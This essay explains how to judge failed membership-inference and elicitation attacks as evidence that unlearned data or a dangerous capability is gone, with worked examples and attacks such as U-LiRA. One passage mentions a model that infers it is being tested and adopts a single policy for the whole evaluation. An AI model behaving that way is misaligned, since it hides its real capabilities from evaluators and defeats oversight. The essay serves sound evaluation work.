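# What a failed attack can and cannot show about a capability or data trace being absent

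## Absence claims as statistical tests

Developers of AI models sometimes have to show that a model lacks something. A person may have asked for their data to be deleted, or a government may want assurance that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon. The usual evidence is that someone tried to find the data in the model, or to get the dangerous help from it, and failed. Such a failure is like the result of a statistical test. Its strength as evidence depends on how often the attempt would have succeeded if the model did have the data or capability.

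In an invented example, a company trains a language model on a large collection of text that includes 1,000 letters from patients to their doctors. The patients object, and the company runs a procedure meant to remove the letters' influence from the model. To check the result, an auditor mixes the 1,000 letters with 1,000 similar letters that were not in the training data, and runs a program that guesses from the model's responses which ones were. The program gets 1,010 of the 2,000 right, where coin flips would get about 1,000, and the company announces that the letters are gone.

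The company's procedure is an example of *unlearning*, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data or learned certain knowledge. The letters are the *forget set*, and the rest of the training data is the *retain set*. One sure way to unlearn is to train a new model on the retain set alone, but this usually costs too much. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4. Most methods therefore adjust the existing model and are meant to approximate what retraining would have produced. The retrained model is still the standard of comparison. It is a *clean reference*, a model that never had the data or knowledge in question.

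The auditor's program did *membership inference*, which means guessing from a model whether a given example was in its training data. This often works because models tend to assign higher probability to text they trained on. *Elicitation*, the counterpart for capabilities, uses prompting, tooling or fine-tuning (a short round of further training) to try to bring out a model's best performance. Here, *attack* means any procedure that tries to detect a data trace or bring out a capability, so it covers both.

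### The test inside a failed attack

The null hypothesis, H0, is that the company's model is a draw from the same distribution as the clean references. We need a distribution because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary randomly in training. Retraining twice therefore gives two different models, and good unlearning should produce a model that could have come from either run. The alternative hypothesis, H1, is that the trace or capability is present.

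An attack gives a *false positive* when it reports a trace in a clean model, and a *false negative* when it finds nothing in a model that holds the trace. The *false positive rate* is how often it reports a trace in clean models. *Power* is how often it reports a trace in models that hold one, which equals one minus the false negative rate.

In the letters audit, the program can only guess when the model is clean, so its count of right answers will average 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 22. If the auditor reports a trace only at 1,038 or more, the false positive rate is just under 5%. Now suppose the unlearning failed completely for 20 letters, so that the program always recognises them but can only guess about the others. Its expected count is then 1,010, exactly what the auditor saw. Such a model reaches 1,038 only about 11% of the time, so the audit would miss the trace almost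 nine times in ten, even with 20 patients fully exposed.

Someone who initially considers "clean" and "20 letters exposed" equally likely should barely change their view when the attack fails. A failure below the threshold has probability 0.95 in the first case and 0.89 in the second, which lowers the probability of exposure from 50% to about 48%. Against 100 exposed letters, the same attack has a power of about 72%, and a failure lowers the probability of exposure from 50% to about 23%. The attack's power depends on the size of the trace, so anyone who quotes a power has to say what size of trace it refers to.

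This approach goes back to Neyman and Pearson's *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). They treated a test as a rule of behaviour that keeps its user from being wrong too often in the long run, and acknowledged that it does not settle whether the hypothesis is true in a particular case. When the data give no ground for rejecting the hypothesis, they describe the choice as "accepting it or remaining in doubt". They also showed that a test's false positive rate is a poor guide to how often it misses a false hypothesis. In one example, they compared two tests of whether a population is more spread out than supposed. Both used five observations and wrongly rejected a true hypothesis 1% of the time. When the real spread was double the supposed one, the better test missed it 42% of the time and the other 49%.

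Clinical trials reported as "negative" have had the same problem. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a comparison of two treatments for variceal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although a reported calculation had called for 1,800. If the treatments differed by the amount worth detecting, the trial had a 5% chance of a statistically significant result, the same chance it would have had at the conventional threshold if the treatments were identical. A nonsignificant result was therefore about equally likely whether or not that difference existed. The investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval allowed differences of up to 20 percentage points.

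In unlearning experiments on image classifiers, Hayes and colleagues found that a commonly used type of membership inference attack was right over 78% of the time before unlearning and less than 55% of the time after unlearning with the two best methods. The drop could equally mean that the methods worked or that the attack was weak, and a stronger attack did generally do better. A *trade-off curve* shows the lowest false negative rate that any test can reach at each false positive rate, and a failed attack may have a much higher false negative rate than this minimum.

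Failing to reject the null hypothesis that a trace is absent is no reason to accept it unless someone has shown that the attack had decent power to detect a trace large enough to matter. An evaluator can also reverse the null hypothesis, presuming the trace is present and requiring the developer to show that any remaining effect is smaller than an agreed margin.

### Three claims of absence

"The letters are gone" could mean at least three things, and each has its own pair of hypotheses.

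| Claim | H0: absent | H1: present |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishability | Unlearned models and models retrained without the forget set follow the same distribution, within a stated tolerance | Some property is more common in one group than the tolerance allows |
| Weights | With full access to the weights and a little fine-tuning, the knowledge returns no faster than a clean reference acquires it | The knowledge returns faster |
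| Attacker | A stated attacker with a stated budget reaches a stated score with probability at most q0 | The same attacker reaches it with probability at least q1, which is larger than q0 |

The indistinguishability claim has a standard definition, which Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out. Write U for the model that results from training on everything and then unlearning, and C for the model that results from training without the forget set. Unlearning satisfies the definition if, for every set R of possible models,

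Pr[U ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[C ∈ R] + δ,

and if the same holds with U and C swapped. Here ε (*epsilon*) limits how far the two probabilities can differ as a ratio, and δ is a small extra allowance. Both come from differential privacy, the mathematical theory of how strongly one person's data can affect a published result. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a property that 20% of clean models have must turn up in between about 18.1% and 22.1% of unlearned ones.

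*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) turns this definition into a test of a developer's promise. The null hypothesis is that the true ε lies below some value, and the auditor tries to reject it while keeping the false positive rate low. Rejection can expose a developer who promised a smaller ε than the algorithm delivers, but failure to reject does not confirm the promise. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) instead compares samples of unlearned and retrained models directly, at ε = 0 and ε = 0.1. It also tests a second null hypothesis, under which unlearning counts as effective if the unlearned models are close to the retrained ones relative to their distance from the originals. This standard is much easier to meet, since a model can move most of the way towards the retrained ones and still carry a trace.

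*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the strictest statement of the weights claim. Information about a fact nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, is gone if the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero. Less formally, if the true answer had been 1949 and the training data had reflected that, the weights after unlearning would be no different. Nobody can measure this directly in a large model, so Deeb and Roger retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and check whether other, independent ones come back. For facts learned during pretraining, this recovered at least 88% of the earlier accuracy with every unlearning method they tried. High recovery shows that the information was still in the weights. Recovery near chance means, in their words,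 that mutual information is "probably low", and how strongly it supports that conclusion again depends on the test's statistical power.

The attacker claim concerns what someone can do with the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses it with two rates: q1, the probability that a given procedure elicits the harm if the risk is high, and q0, the same probability if the risk is acceptable. q0 need not be zero. If both rates are 0.9, the procedure succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, so a failure gives no evidence about which kind was tested. A high q1 is therefore not enough to make an attack informative.

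### Passing one claim and failing another

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built a model whose outputs matched a clean reference but whose weights still held knowledge the reference lacked. They trained a small language model on English and Korean text, and a clean reference on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the reference's output probabilities on both languages until the difference was close to zero. Anyone comparing outputs on that kind of text would have concluded that the Korean was gone. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it far faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference, so the advantage must have come from what remained in the bilingual model's old weights. These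 models had only 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but one counterexample is enough to show that a capability missing from a model's outputs may still be present in its weights.

Even a match on outputs may hold only for the questions the evaluator chose. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang (2026) trained models on made-up facts and examined the usual check, which compares an unlearned model with a retrained one on the questions used in unlearning. The check could favour methods that still retained related facts held out of it. On those facts, the candidates that passed were 2.82 nats from the never-learned level, a factor of about 17 in probability.

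The opposite failure is just as easy to construct. Suppose the company retrains from scratch without the 1,000 letters, which makes the indistinguishability claim true by construction. Letters to doctors resemble one another, so the new model may still predict large parts of the deleted ones from its other training data. Triantafillou and colleagues stress that the standard definition requires removing only the *additional* knowledge that came from training on the forget set. They call this "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, where the clean reference must be trained without any example of the concept, including those nobody listed. A membership inference attack on the listed examples can fail while the model retains knowledge of the subject. Some abilities, such as detecting edges in images, may come from so many kinds of example that there is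 no natural subset to leave out. Such an ability has no obvious clean reference, so the attacker claim is about the only one left to test.

A model can also pass the attacker claim and fail the others. If it refuses every question about the letters, or its developer has crudely pushed down the probability of the right answers, it may defeat an attacker who can only type prompts, even though it still holds the information and looks nothing like a clean reference. Other models overshoot. *UNO* (2025) reports that, under relearning attacks on image generators, every unlearned model trained on handwritten digits recovered less of the forgotten class than a retrained model did, while every unlearned model trained on a dataset of faces recovered more. The digit models pass a one-sided weights claim but are still, strictly speaking, distinguishable from clean ones.

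Researchers disagree about which of these claims should be called "unlearning". *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) reserves the term for deleting a specified forget set, judged by comparison with a model retrained without it, because rules about what a model may output depend on the application and on someone's choices. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) take the opposite view in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*. They argue that people should prefer a model that trained on a person's data but is guaranteed not to reveal private facts about them over one that never trained on the data but may reveal such facts.

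Their argument that a small change in a network's weights can greatly change its outputs seems weaker than it looks. The premise is true, but the standard definition compares *distributions* of models, and if two distributions of weights agree within ε and δ, so do the distributions of anything computed from those weights, including outputs. Their better argument is that the retrained model can itself misbehave, since generative models have reproduced copyrighted content without explicit training on it. A patient who fears exposure has good reason to care about such misbehavior, and may not care much about ε.

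### What counts as one trial

Every rate in these hypotheses is a rate over repetitions of something, and evaluators often leave the something unstated.

For the indistinguishability claim, one trial is one run of training and unlearning, so running many trials takes a lot of compute. Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers and unlearned 40 different forget sets from each. This produced 10,240 unlearned models, but the 40 from the same classifier are not independent of one another. A company with one large language model has only one draw from the distribution. It can test that model, but it learns very little about how its unlearning procedure would behave on the next run.

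The invented audit drew its 2,000 trials from a different source. Each trial is one example, as in the membership inference game that Hayes and colleagues define. A fair coin decides whether the attacker receives an item from the forget set or one the model never saw, and the attacker guesses which. The result describes the attacker's average accuracy over letters of this kind for this one model, and an individual patient may be among the 20 whose results the average does not show.

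Tests of harmful behaviour usually use the prompt as the unit, and published reports can get the counting wrong. Kaur examines Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave an answer judged more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases out of 328 prompts. That supports a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But the evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, so they scored 1,640 responses while counting prompts. Users receive responses, and the card's figures are not enough to calculate the rate per response.

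When a skilled attacker chooses each probe in light of the last answer, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred probes. Replicating it means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Kaur calls confusion on this point the most likely way to misuse the statistics in the evaluator's favour. Five failed campaigns of a hundred probes each are five trials, which show with 95% confidence only that a campaign's chance of success is below about 45%, since at that rate all five would still fail about one time in twenty. An evaluator who counted 500 independent trials would report, with the same confidence, that the success rate is below 0.6%.

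### Access and budget in the hypothesis

As Kaur points out, a success rate depends on the procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling as well as the model. Changing any of the first four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. "The knowledge cannot be extracted" is therefore not a hypothesis until someone specifies who is trying to extract it and with what.

An absence claim first has to specify what access to the model it assumes. *Machine Unlearning: Linear Filtration for Logit-based Classifiers* (2020) distinguishes strong unlearning, where the weights have the same distribution as after retraining, from weak unlearning, where only the outputs do. Strong unlearning implies weak, but the Korean experiment shows that weak unlearning can fall far short of strong. A company that only sells access through an interface might reasonably test for weak unlearning,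 but if it publishes the weights, that test no longer covers what people can do with the model. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) also separates claims about a model from claims about a system, which may keep the same material in a search index, a cache or a memory. The patients' letters could be gone from the weights and still appear in answers because the product looks them up.

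Budget also matters because an attacker with enough of it can put the knowledge into the model. Any capable model fine-tuned on the 1,000 letters will recite them, even if it had never seen them before. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that even a prompt can add knowledge in this way. One well-known attack places 100 optimised tokens (the word pieces a model reads) before each question in a multiple-choice biology test of nearly 1,300 questions, and reaches about 55% accuracy. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a prefix can carry roughly 1,500 bits, and encoding the right answers to 55% of the questions takes about 1,430. The prefix could therefore hold the answers, although it would be surprising if an optimiser that saw fewer than ten questions had encoded the answers to the rest. Even so, evaluators can't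 treat the attack's success as proof of leftover knowledge until they rule this possibility out. Feng and colleagues want evaluators to state an "injection budget", a cap on how much information the attack may add. Under that cap, an evaluator can run the same attack on a clean reference and measure q0 directly.

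## What a weak attack says about the best attack

Even when the access and the budget are fixed, an evaluator could run a huge number of attacks, some much better than others, but runs only one or perhaps a dozen. An absence claim covers every attack that the access allows, including those nobody has thought of yet, so the evaluator needs to know how the failed attack compares with the best possible one.

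### The best possible test

Let P be the distribution of clean models and Q the distribution of models that hold the trace. A test takes one model and either reports a trace or doesn't, and it may toss coins along the way. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, define the trade-off function as

T(P, Q)(a) = the smallest false negative rate among all tests whose false positive rate is at most a.

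The graph of T(P, Q) is the trade-off curve. Someone who ignores the model and reports a trace at random 5% of the time has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 95%. The same guessing is possible at any false positive rate a, so T(P, Q)(a) is never above 1 − a, and the curve lies on or below the diagonal. If P and Q are the same, no test can do better than guessing, so the curve is the diagonal. The curve is zero everywhere if some test never makes a mistake.

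The Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies the test that reaches the curve. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of an observation x under P and Q. The best test reports a trace when the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) is above a threshold η, and tosses a weighted coin when the ratio equals η (Askin, Dette and colleagues, 2025, *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting*). The tester chooses η and the coin's weight so that the false positive rate is exactly a.

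To see why this works, suppose an auditor prompts a model with the opening of one of the patients' letters and sorts the response into one of four kinds, with these invented probabilities:

| Response | Clean model | Model with the trace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the rest of the letter | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| Paraphrases it correctly | 4% | 20% | 5 |
| Continues vaguely | 45% | 40% | 0.9 |
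| Refuses | 50% | 20% | 0.4 |

Suppose an auditor can accept a false positive rate of 5%. Reporting a trace whenever the model quotes the letter gives a power of 20% at a false positive rate of 1%. Reporting correct paraphrases as well adds 20 percentage points of power and 4 of false positives, which brings the power to 40% at a false positive rate of 5%. If the auditor instead reported a trace for one in nine vague continuations and for nothing else, the false positive rate would also be 5%, but the power would be 4.4%. The ratio is the power each response adds per unit of false positives, so it makes sense to start with the responses that have the highest ratio.

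The general proof uses the same logic to compare the ratio test with any other test that stays within the false-positive budget. q is at least η times p where only the ratio test reports a trace, and at most η times p where only the other test does. Switching to the ratio test therefore adds at least η times as many true positives as false positives, and removes at most η times as many true positives as false positives. Since the ratio test uses the whole budget, it has at least as many false positives as the other test, so its power is at least as high.

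Nobody can run this test on a large model, because it requires the probability of a particular set of weights under two different training histories. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) frames membership inference this way, with one distribution for models trained on a given example and another for models trained without it, and finds the ratio intractable even for image classifiers. The paper instead computes the likelihood ratio for a single number, the model's loss on the example, which measures how badly the model predicts it. This gives the best test that uses only the loss, which may be much worse than the best test that uses the whole model.

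### The Gaussian curve

The trade-off curve has a simple formula when the evidence comes down to one score with a bell-shaped distribution. Suppose the score has mean 0 in clean models and mean μ in models with the trace, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The likelihood ratio is then e^(μx − μ²/2), which grows with the score x, so the best test reports a trace when the score is above some cutoff t. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The false positive rate is a = 1 − Φ(t) and the false negative rate is Φ(t − μ). Solving the first equation for t and putting it into the second gives

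G_μ(a) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ).

The curve depends only on μ, the distance between the two means in standard deviations. Dong and colleagues describe μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. At μ = 3 a tester can hold both error rates to about 7% at once.

They also use trade-off curves to define privacy. A randomised procedure M is *f-differentially private* if T(M(S), M(S′)) ≥ f for every two datasets S and S′ that differ in one person's record, where f is a trade-off curve that serves as the promised minimum. The tolerance with ε and δ is the special case

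f(a) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · a, e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − a)}.

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no test with a false positive rate of 5% can have a power above about 5.5%. A proof of this guarantee covers every attack, including future ones. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (Su, 2024) gives this as a main reason for using differential privacy, since defending against attacks one at a time "would be endless and ad hoc".

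### Why an attack can only understate the difference

An attack uses only some function of the model, such as a loss, a batch of answers, or a test score after fine-tuning, and this can discard most of the evidence. Suppose the auditor who distinguished four kinds of response now records only whether the model refused. A clean model answers 50% of the time and a model with the trace 80% of the time. To keep the false positive rate at 5%, the auditor can report a trace for only one in ten answers, chosen at random. The power drops from 40% to 8%, even though the prompt and the models are unchanged.

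Throwing away evidence can never make clean and traced models *easier* to tell apart. Dong and colleagues prove this in a few lines:

1. The attack turns a model m into a result s(m), possibly with some randomness.
2. The attacker applies a rule r to the result, which gives the verdict "trace" or "no trace".
3. Doing s and then r is itself a way of getting from a model to a verdict. It is therefore a test of P against Q, with the same two error rates as the attack.
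4. T(P, Q)(a) is the smallest false negative rate among *all* tests with a false positive rate of at most a. The attack is one of those tests, so it cannot have a smaller one.

The attack's pair of error rates therefore lies on or above the true curve. Statisticians call this a data-processing inequality. Kaur applies it to evaluations of AI models and concludes that rescoring, relabelling or aggregating the results cannot increase the evidence they provide. In *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy*, Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi (2025) treat even the final verdict as processing that reduces everything the tester observed to a yes or no.

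Fine-tuning often reveals knowledge that prompting missed, which is consistent with the inequality. In the Korean experiment, for instance, fine-tuning separated two models whose outputs nearly matched. It started from the weights, which already differed, and made that difference easy to read. The earlier comparison had used only the outputs, which discarded most of the difference. The inequality also applies to an attack that injects new knowledge, as long as the attacker treats clean and traced models alike.

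### What success and failure rule out

Suppose a developer promises that the true curve is no lower than G₁, the borderline case. At a false positive rate of 5%, this means a false negative rate of at least 74%. If an attack achieves a false negative rate of 64% there, the promise is false, because the true curve must be at or below 64% at that point. The same attack also limits the curve at other false positive rates. For example, an attacker can run it one time in five and otherwise report nothing, which gives a false positive rate of 1% and a power of 7.2%, so the best test at 1% must have at least that much power.

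Askin and colleagues built an auditor that works this way. It estimates where a procedure's true curve falls furthest below the promised one, computes a confidence region for the pair of error rates at that point, and rejects the promise if the promised curve lies outside the region. (Auditors can also convert error counts into a lower bound on epsilon.)

Now suppose the attack has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 95%. The true curve must then be at or below 95% at a false positive rate of 5%, but this holds for every trade-off curve, because guessing achieves the same rates. The failed attack therefore rules out nothing, and the true curve could be the diagonal, G₁, G₃ or zero everywhere.

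An attack's results, however precisely measured, are compatible with every candidate for the true curve that lies below the attack's curve. In general, even a candidate far below it is not made implausible by the results. This follows from a theorem that David Blackwell published in the early 1950s, which is the converse of the data-processing inequality. If T(P, Q) is at or below T(P′, Q′) everywhere, then some randomised procedure turns P into P′ and Q into Q′. So if a candidate below the attack's curve were true, some way of processing the models would give exactly the attack's curve.

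The theorem guarantees only that such a procedure exists, not that the auditor's attack is one. Testing the attack on positive controls may give the auditor good grounds for thinking that it isn't, but those grounds come from the controls, not from the failure. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies the same asymmetry to claims about what drives a language model's explanations of its own answers. A negative result supports only the verdict "not established", because a different subspace, a nonlinear encoding or an untested component could carry the influence that the test missed.

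### A weak statistic in numbers

A poor choice of statistic can make an attack much weaker than the best one. Let S be the best available score, with μ = 2. The auditor doesn't know how to compute S and instead uses W = 0.1 · S + √0.99 · Z, where Z is random noise unrelated to the trace. The correlation between W and S is 0.1, both among clean models and among models with the trace. W also has a standard deviation of 1, but its mean rises by only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 when the trace is present. The auditor therefore gets the curve G₀.₂, although the true curve is G₂.

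| | Best score (μ = 2) | Weak score (μ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a 5% false positive rate | 64% | 7.4% |
| Power at a 0.1% false positive rate | 14% | 0.19% |
| Balanced accuracy | 84% | 54% |
| Probability of a trace after a failure at 5%, starting from 50% | 28% | 49% |

*Balanced accuracy* is how often a test is right when half the cases are clean and half have the trace. Here it equals Φ(μ/2) when the cutoff is halfway between the two means. An auditor who mistook the weak score's curve for the true one would rate the model as clearly private on Dong and colleagues' scale, when it is well past the borderline.

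More observations can make up for an attack's weakness. As Su explains, independent Gaussian observations combine into a Gaussian curve whose μ is the square root of the sum of the squared μ's. One hundred independent observations of the weak score therefore give √(100 × 0.2²) = 2, the same as one observation of the best score. Statisticians call this 100-to-1 ratio relative efficiency, which *Relative Efficiency of Tests* (van der Vaart, 1998) defines by the numbers of observations that two tests need to reach the same false positive rate and power. In this example the ratio is one over the squared correlation. *The Relation Between Pitman's Asymptotic Relative Efficiency of Two Tests* (1963) is about the connection between efficiency and correlation.

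As the correlation falls, the number of observations of the weak score needed to match one observation of the best score grows quickly. It is 10,000 at a correlation of 0.01 and a million at 0.001. The company in the letters example has only 1,000 letters, so an auditor who needs a separate letter for each observation would run out long before reaching either number. At a correlation of zero, the weak score has the same distribution whether or not the trace is there, so no number of observations helps. An auditor who can only ask questions is in this position if the model refuses every question about the letters.

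The combined μ also depends heavily on the observations being independent. Suppose some of the noise comes from the model itself, perhaps because it writes fluent medical prose, so that any two observations have a correlation of 0.1 for reasons unrelated to the trace. One hundred observations then give a combined μ of 0.61 instead of 2, and infinitely many give only 0.63. At a false positive rate of 5%, the power never exceeds about 16%. Kaur describes an extreme version, in which a model infers that it is being tested and adopts a single policy for the whole evaluation. Its answers then depend on its real capabilities only through that policy, so no number of answers can carry more information about those capabilities than the policy does.

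### Too few trials, or too little edge

An attack's *edge* is its power minus its false positive rate. An evaluator can miss a trace because there are too few trials to detect the attack's edge, or because the attack has almost no edge. Both cases produce results that look like chance, but they need different remedies.

The weak score has a balanced accuracy of 54% on individual letters. If the auditor applies it to 100 letters, half of them from the training data, a test of whether the accuracy is above 50% would detect the score's advantage over chance only about 20% of the time, at a 5% false positive rate. With 2,000 letters it would do so about 97% of the time, so the auditor's problem with 100 letters was too few trials. With the best score, whose accuracy is 84%, the test would succeed about 90% of the time with only 20 letters.

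If the score's correlation with the best score is 0.001, its accuracy is about 50.04%, and the auditor would need close to ten million letters to have an 80% chance of detecting that it beats chance. Collecting that many letters is impractical, so the auditor should look for a better attack. A more sensitive attack can need far fewer observations. Kaur compares a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones with a benchmark on which the harm rate per prompt is 1 in 1,000 for unsafe models and 1 in 2,000 for safe ones. One failed campaign is as strong evidence that a model is safe as about 4,400 harmless answers on the benchmark.

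Checks can show that an instrument works even when a study has too little power to detect the effect it is looking for. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of how models handle emotion in audio, notes that a negative result with positive controls "can still be a negative result about nothing at all", and gives an example from its own physiological measurements. The researchers checked that their recordings lined up with the events and ran positive controls on each person separately. They also cleaned up the signal in a way that made a known effect easier to detect, but the effect they were looking for still didn't grow. This is good evidence that the instrument worked. They then calculated their power with 30 trials per person and found that the analysis of individuals could not have detected any plausible effect.

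### Why average accuracy misleads

Evaluators often summarise an attack by its balanced accuracy, which equals 50% plus half the edge. An attack that identifies 1% of the training examples with certainty and calls everything else a non-member has a balanced accuracy of 50.5%, because it is right about all of the non-members and 1% of the members. That looks like a failed attack, even though it reveals that the people behind that 1% had their data used for training.

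The auditor in the letters example got 1,010 of 2,000 guesses right, which is also 50.5%. Very different sets of guesses could produce this total. If the program labeled about half the letters as members and was right slightly more often than not, the result looks like luck. But if it labeled only ten letters as members and was right about all ten, the probability of doing so by luck is below one in a thousand. An auditor who had planned in advance to check the program's most confident "member" guesses would then have found strong evidence of a trace in a result that the company announced as a success.

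Two attacks with the same accuracy can thus have very different curves. A Gaussian score with a balanced accuracy of 50.5% has a μ of about 0.025, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% its power is 0.11%, barely better than guessing. The attack that is certain about 1% of members has the same balanced accuracy, but its power is 1% with no false positives. Carlini and colleagues similarly compare an attack that always succeeds on a known 0.1% of users, and guesses about the rest, with one that is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is useful.

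Accuracy can also make an attack look good when it can't reliably identify members. In one experiment, researchers trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures, held out another 25,000, and tried a simple attack that calls a picture a member when the model's loss on it is low. The attack's balanced accuracy was 60%. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which it was most confident were members, it was right only 48% of the time. It found no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and did no better than chance at any false positive rate below 20%. Its accuracy came from recognising *non-members*, and it was right about every picture in the 1% with the highest loss.

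Confident recognition of non-members, as in that last result, is good evidence of absence only in a model that nobody has altered. The evidence is a high loss, and crude suppression of the letters raises their loss too. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) does recommend measuring how confidently an attack recognizes non-members for some purposes, such as cleaning a dataset.

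Averaging over all possible cutoffs, as the popular AUC summary does, doesn't solve the problem. AUC is the area under the graph of power against false positive rate, and much of that area comes from false positive rates that no auditor would accept. In one comparison in *ImpMIA* (2025), the GradNorm attack looked competitive on AUC because the non-members happened to get low-confidence predictions, but it failed at very low false positive rates. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting power at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, and the full curve on a logarithmic scale.

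*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026) objects that this still overlooks how rare members usually are. The objection is right about real-world attackers. If an attack has a power of 1% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and half the candidates are members, about 91% of the candidates it flags as members are correctly flagged. If one candidate in 1,000 is a member, only about 1% are. An auditor's position is different, because the auditor chose the mix of letters and wants to know whether the model responds differently to members. A power ten times the false positive rate shows that it does, however rare members are in the wider population.

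### A limit on this attack's edge

A failed attack sets an upper limit on its own edge. If the 2,000 guesses in the letters audit are independent, 1,010 correct answers give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 52.4% on the program's accuracy. Its edge at the auditor's cutoff is therefore at most about 4.7 percentage points. That limit is still consistent with the program always recognising some 90 letters and guessing about the rest.

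If the program's scores are Gaussian and its cutoff was halfway between the means, the limit on its accuracy means its μ is at most about 0.12. In the correlation example, an attack's μ was the best attack's μ multiplied by the correlation between their scores, so the audit limits only this product. If the correlation is 0.5, the best attack has a μ of at most 0.24 and a power of about 8% at a 5% false positive rate, which puts the patients at little risk. But with a correlation of 0.06, the best attack could have a μ of 2 and a power of 64%, and the program would still have scored 1,010.

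## Choosing an attack on supposedly deleted data

Nobody can compute the best possible score, so auditors can't measure how closely an attack's score follows it. They can still choose a stronger attack. For deleted training data, that mostly means using more knowledge of how each example would look in a clean model, which requires extra training runs.

### From one threshold to a test for each example

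The attack that takes the least compute uses only the audited model and one loss threshold for all examples. The auditor computes the model's loss on each letter and reports every letter below the threshold as a training example. To set the threshold, the auditor can take half of the forget set and an equal number of examples the model never saw, find the value that best separates the two groups, and apply it to the remaining examples.

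A trained classifier can replace the threshold and use more of the model's output, such as its confidence in every possible answer. The auditor trains the classifier on examples whose status is known, from either the audited model or *shadow models*. The auditor trains shadow models on similar data to know exactly which examples each one saw. Hayes and colleagues call both the threshold and the classifier *population attacks* because each applies the same rule to every example.

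A *per-example attack* has a separate rule for each example. The auditor trains many shadow models, some with a particular letter and some without it, and learns what score that letter gets in each case.

Setting a separate threshold for each letter helps because some letters are easy to predict whether or not a model trained on them. A request for a repeat prescription, for example, resembles thousands of others and is easier to predict than a long account of a rare disease. Suppose that losses in clean models have a standard deviation of 0.5 between letters, that a single letter's loss has a standard deviation of only 0.1 between clean models, and that failed unlearning leaves every loss 0.2 too low. For a single letter, 0.2 is two standard deviations, so a per-example attack has a balanced accuracy of 84% and a power of 64% at a 5% false positive rate. With one threshold for all letters,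 the differences between letters hide most of the shift, and an attack on the same model has a balanced accuracy of only 58% and a power of 11%.

### How U-LiRA works

Hayes and colleagues built a per-example attack called U-LiRA by adapting Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack to unlearning. For one example, it works like this:

1. Train a shadow model on a dataset that includes the example.
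2. Run the developer's unlearning procedure on that model to remove the example, and record the example's score in the result. For a classifier, the score is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label.
3. Train another shadow model on the same dataset without the example, and record the score there.
4. Repeat these steps many times, then fit one normal curve to the "unlearned" scores and another to the "never seen" scores.
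5. Compute the example's score in the audited model. If the "unlearned" curve is higher at that point, report the example as a former training example.

Suppose the scores for one example average 2.0 after unlearning and 1.0 when the model never saw it, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the audited model gives 1.8. At that score, the "unlearned" curve is about 3.3 times as high as the "never saw it" curve. This is the Neyman-Pearson ratio for a single score, and U-LiRA converts it to a 77% probability of membership.

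An ordinary membership inference attack has no equivalent of step 2. To carry out step 2, the auditor needs the unlearning code and its settings as well as the training recipe.

The training runs are the main cost. The auditor can use each shadow model to test many examples, since it is trained on some and not others, but still needs dozens of models. Twenty training runs at the $100 million estimated for GPT-4 would cost $2 billion. U-LiRA is therefore realistic for small models and for data added during fine-tuning. For a large model's pretraining data, auditors have to rely on cheaper attacks or on canaries planted in advance.

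U-LiRA also assumes that the scores follow normal distributions, which unlearning can break. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the unlearned scores form two humps but have almost the same overall mean and variance as the never-seen scores. U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time, while a version that fitted a smoothed histogram was right nearly 80% of the time. So even an attack that uses a lot of compute can fail because of a poor modelling choice.

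### The experiments that established the problem

Hayes and colleagues tested U-LiRA on their 256 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Each forget set held 200 pictures from one class. Half of the 10,240 unlearned models for each method served as shadow models and the other half as targets. Each picture had 128 shadow models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it.

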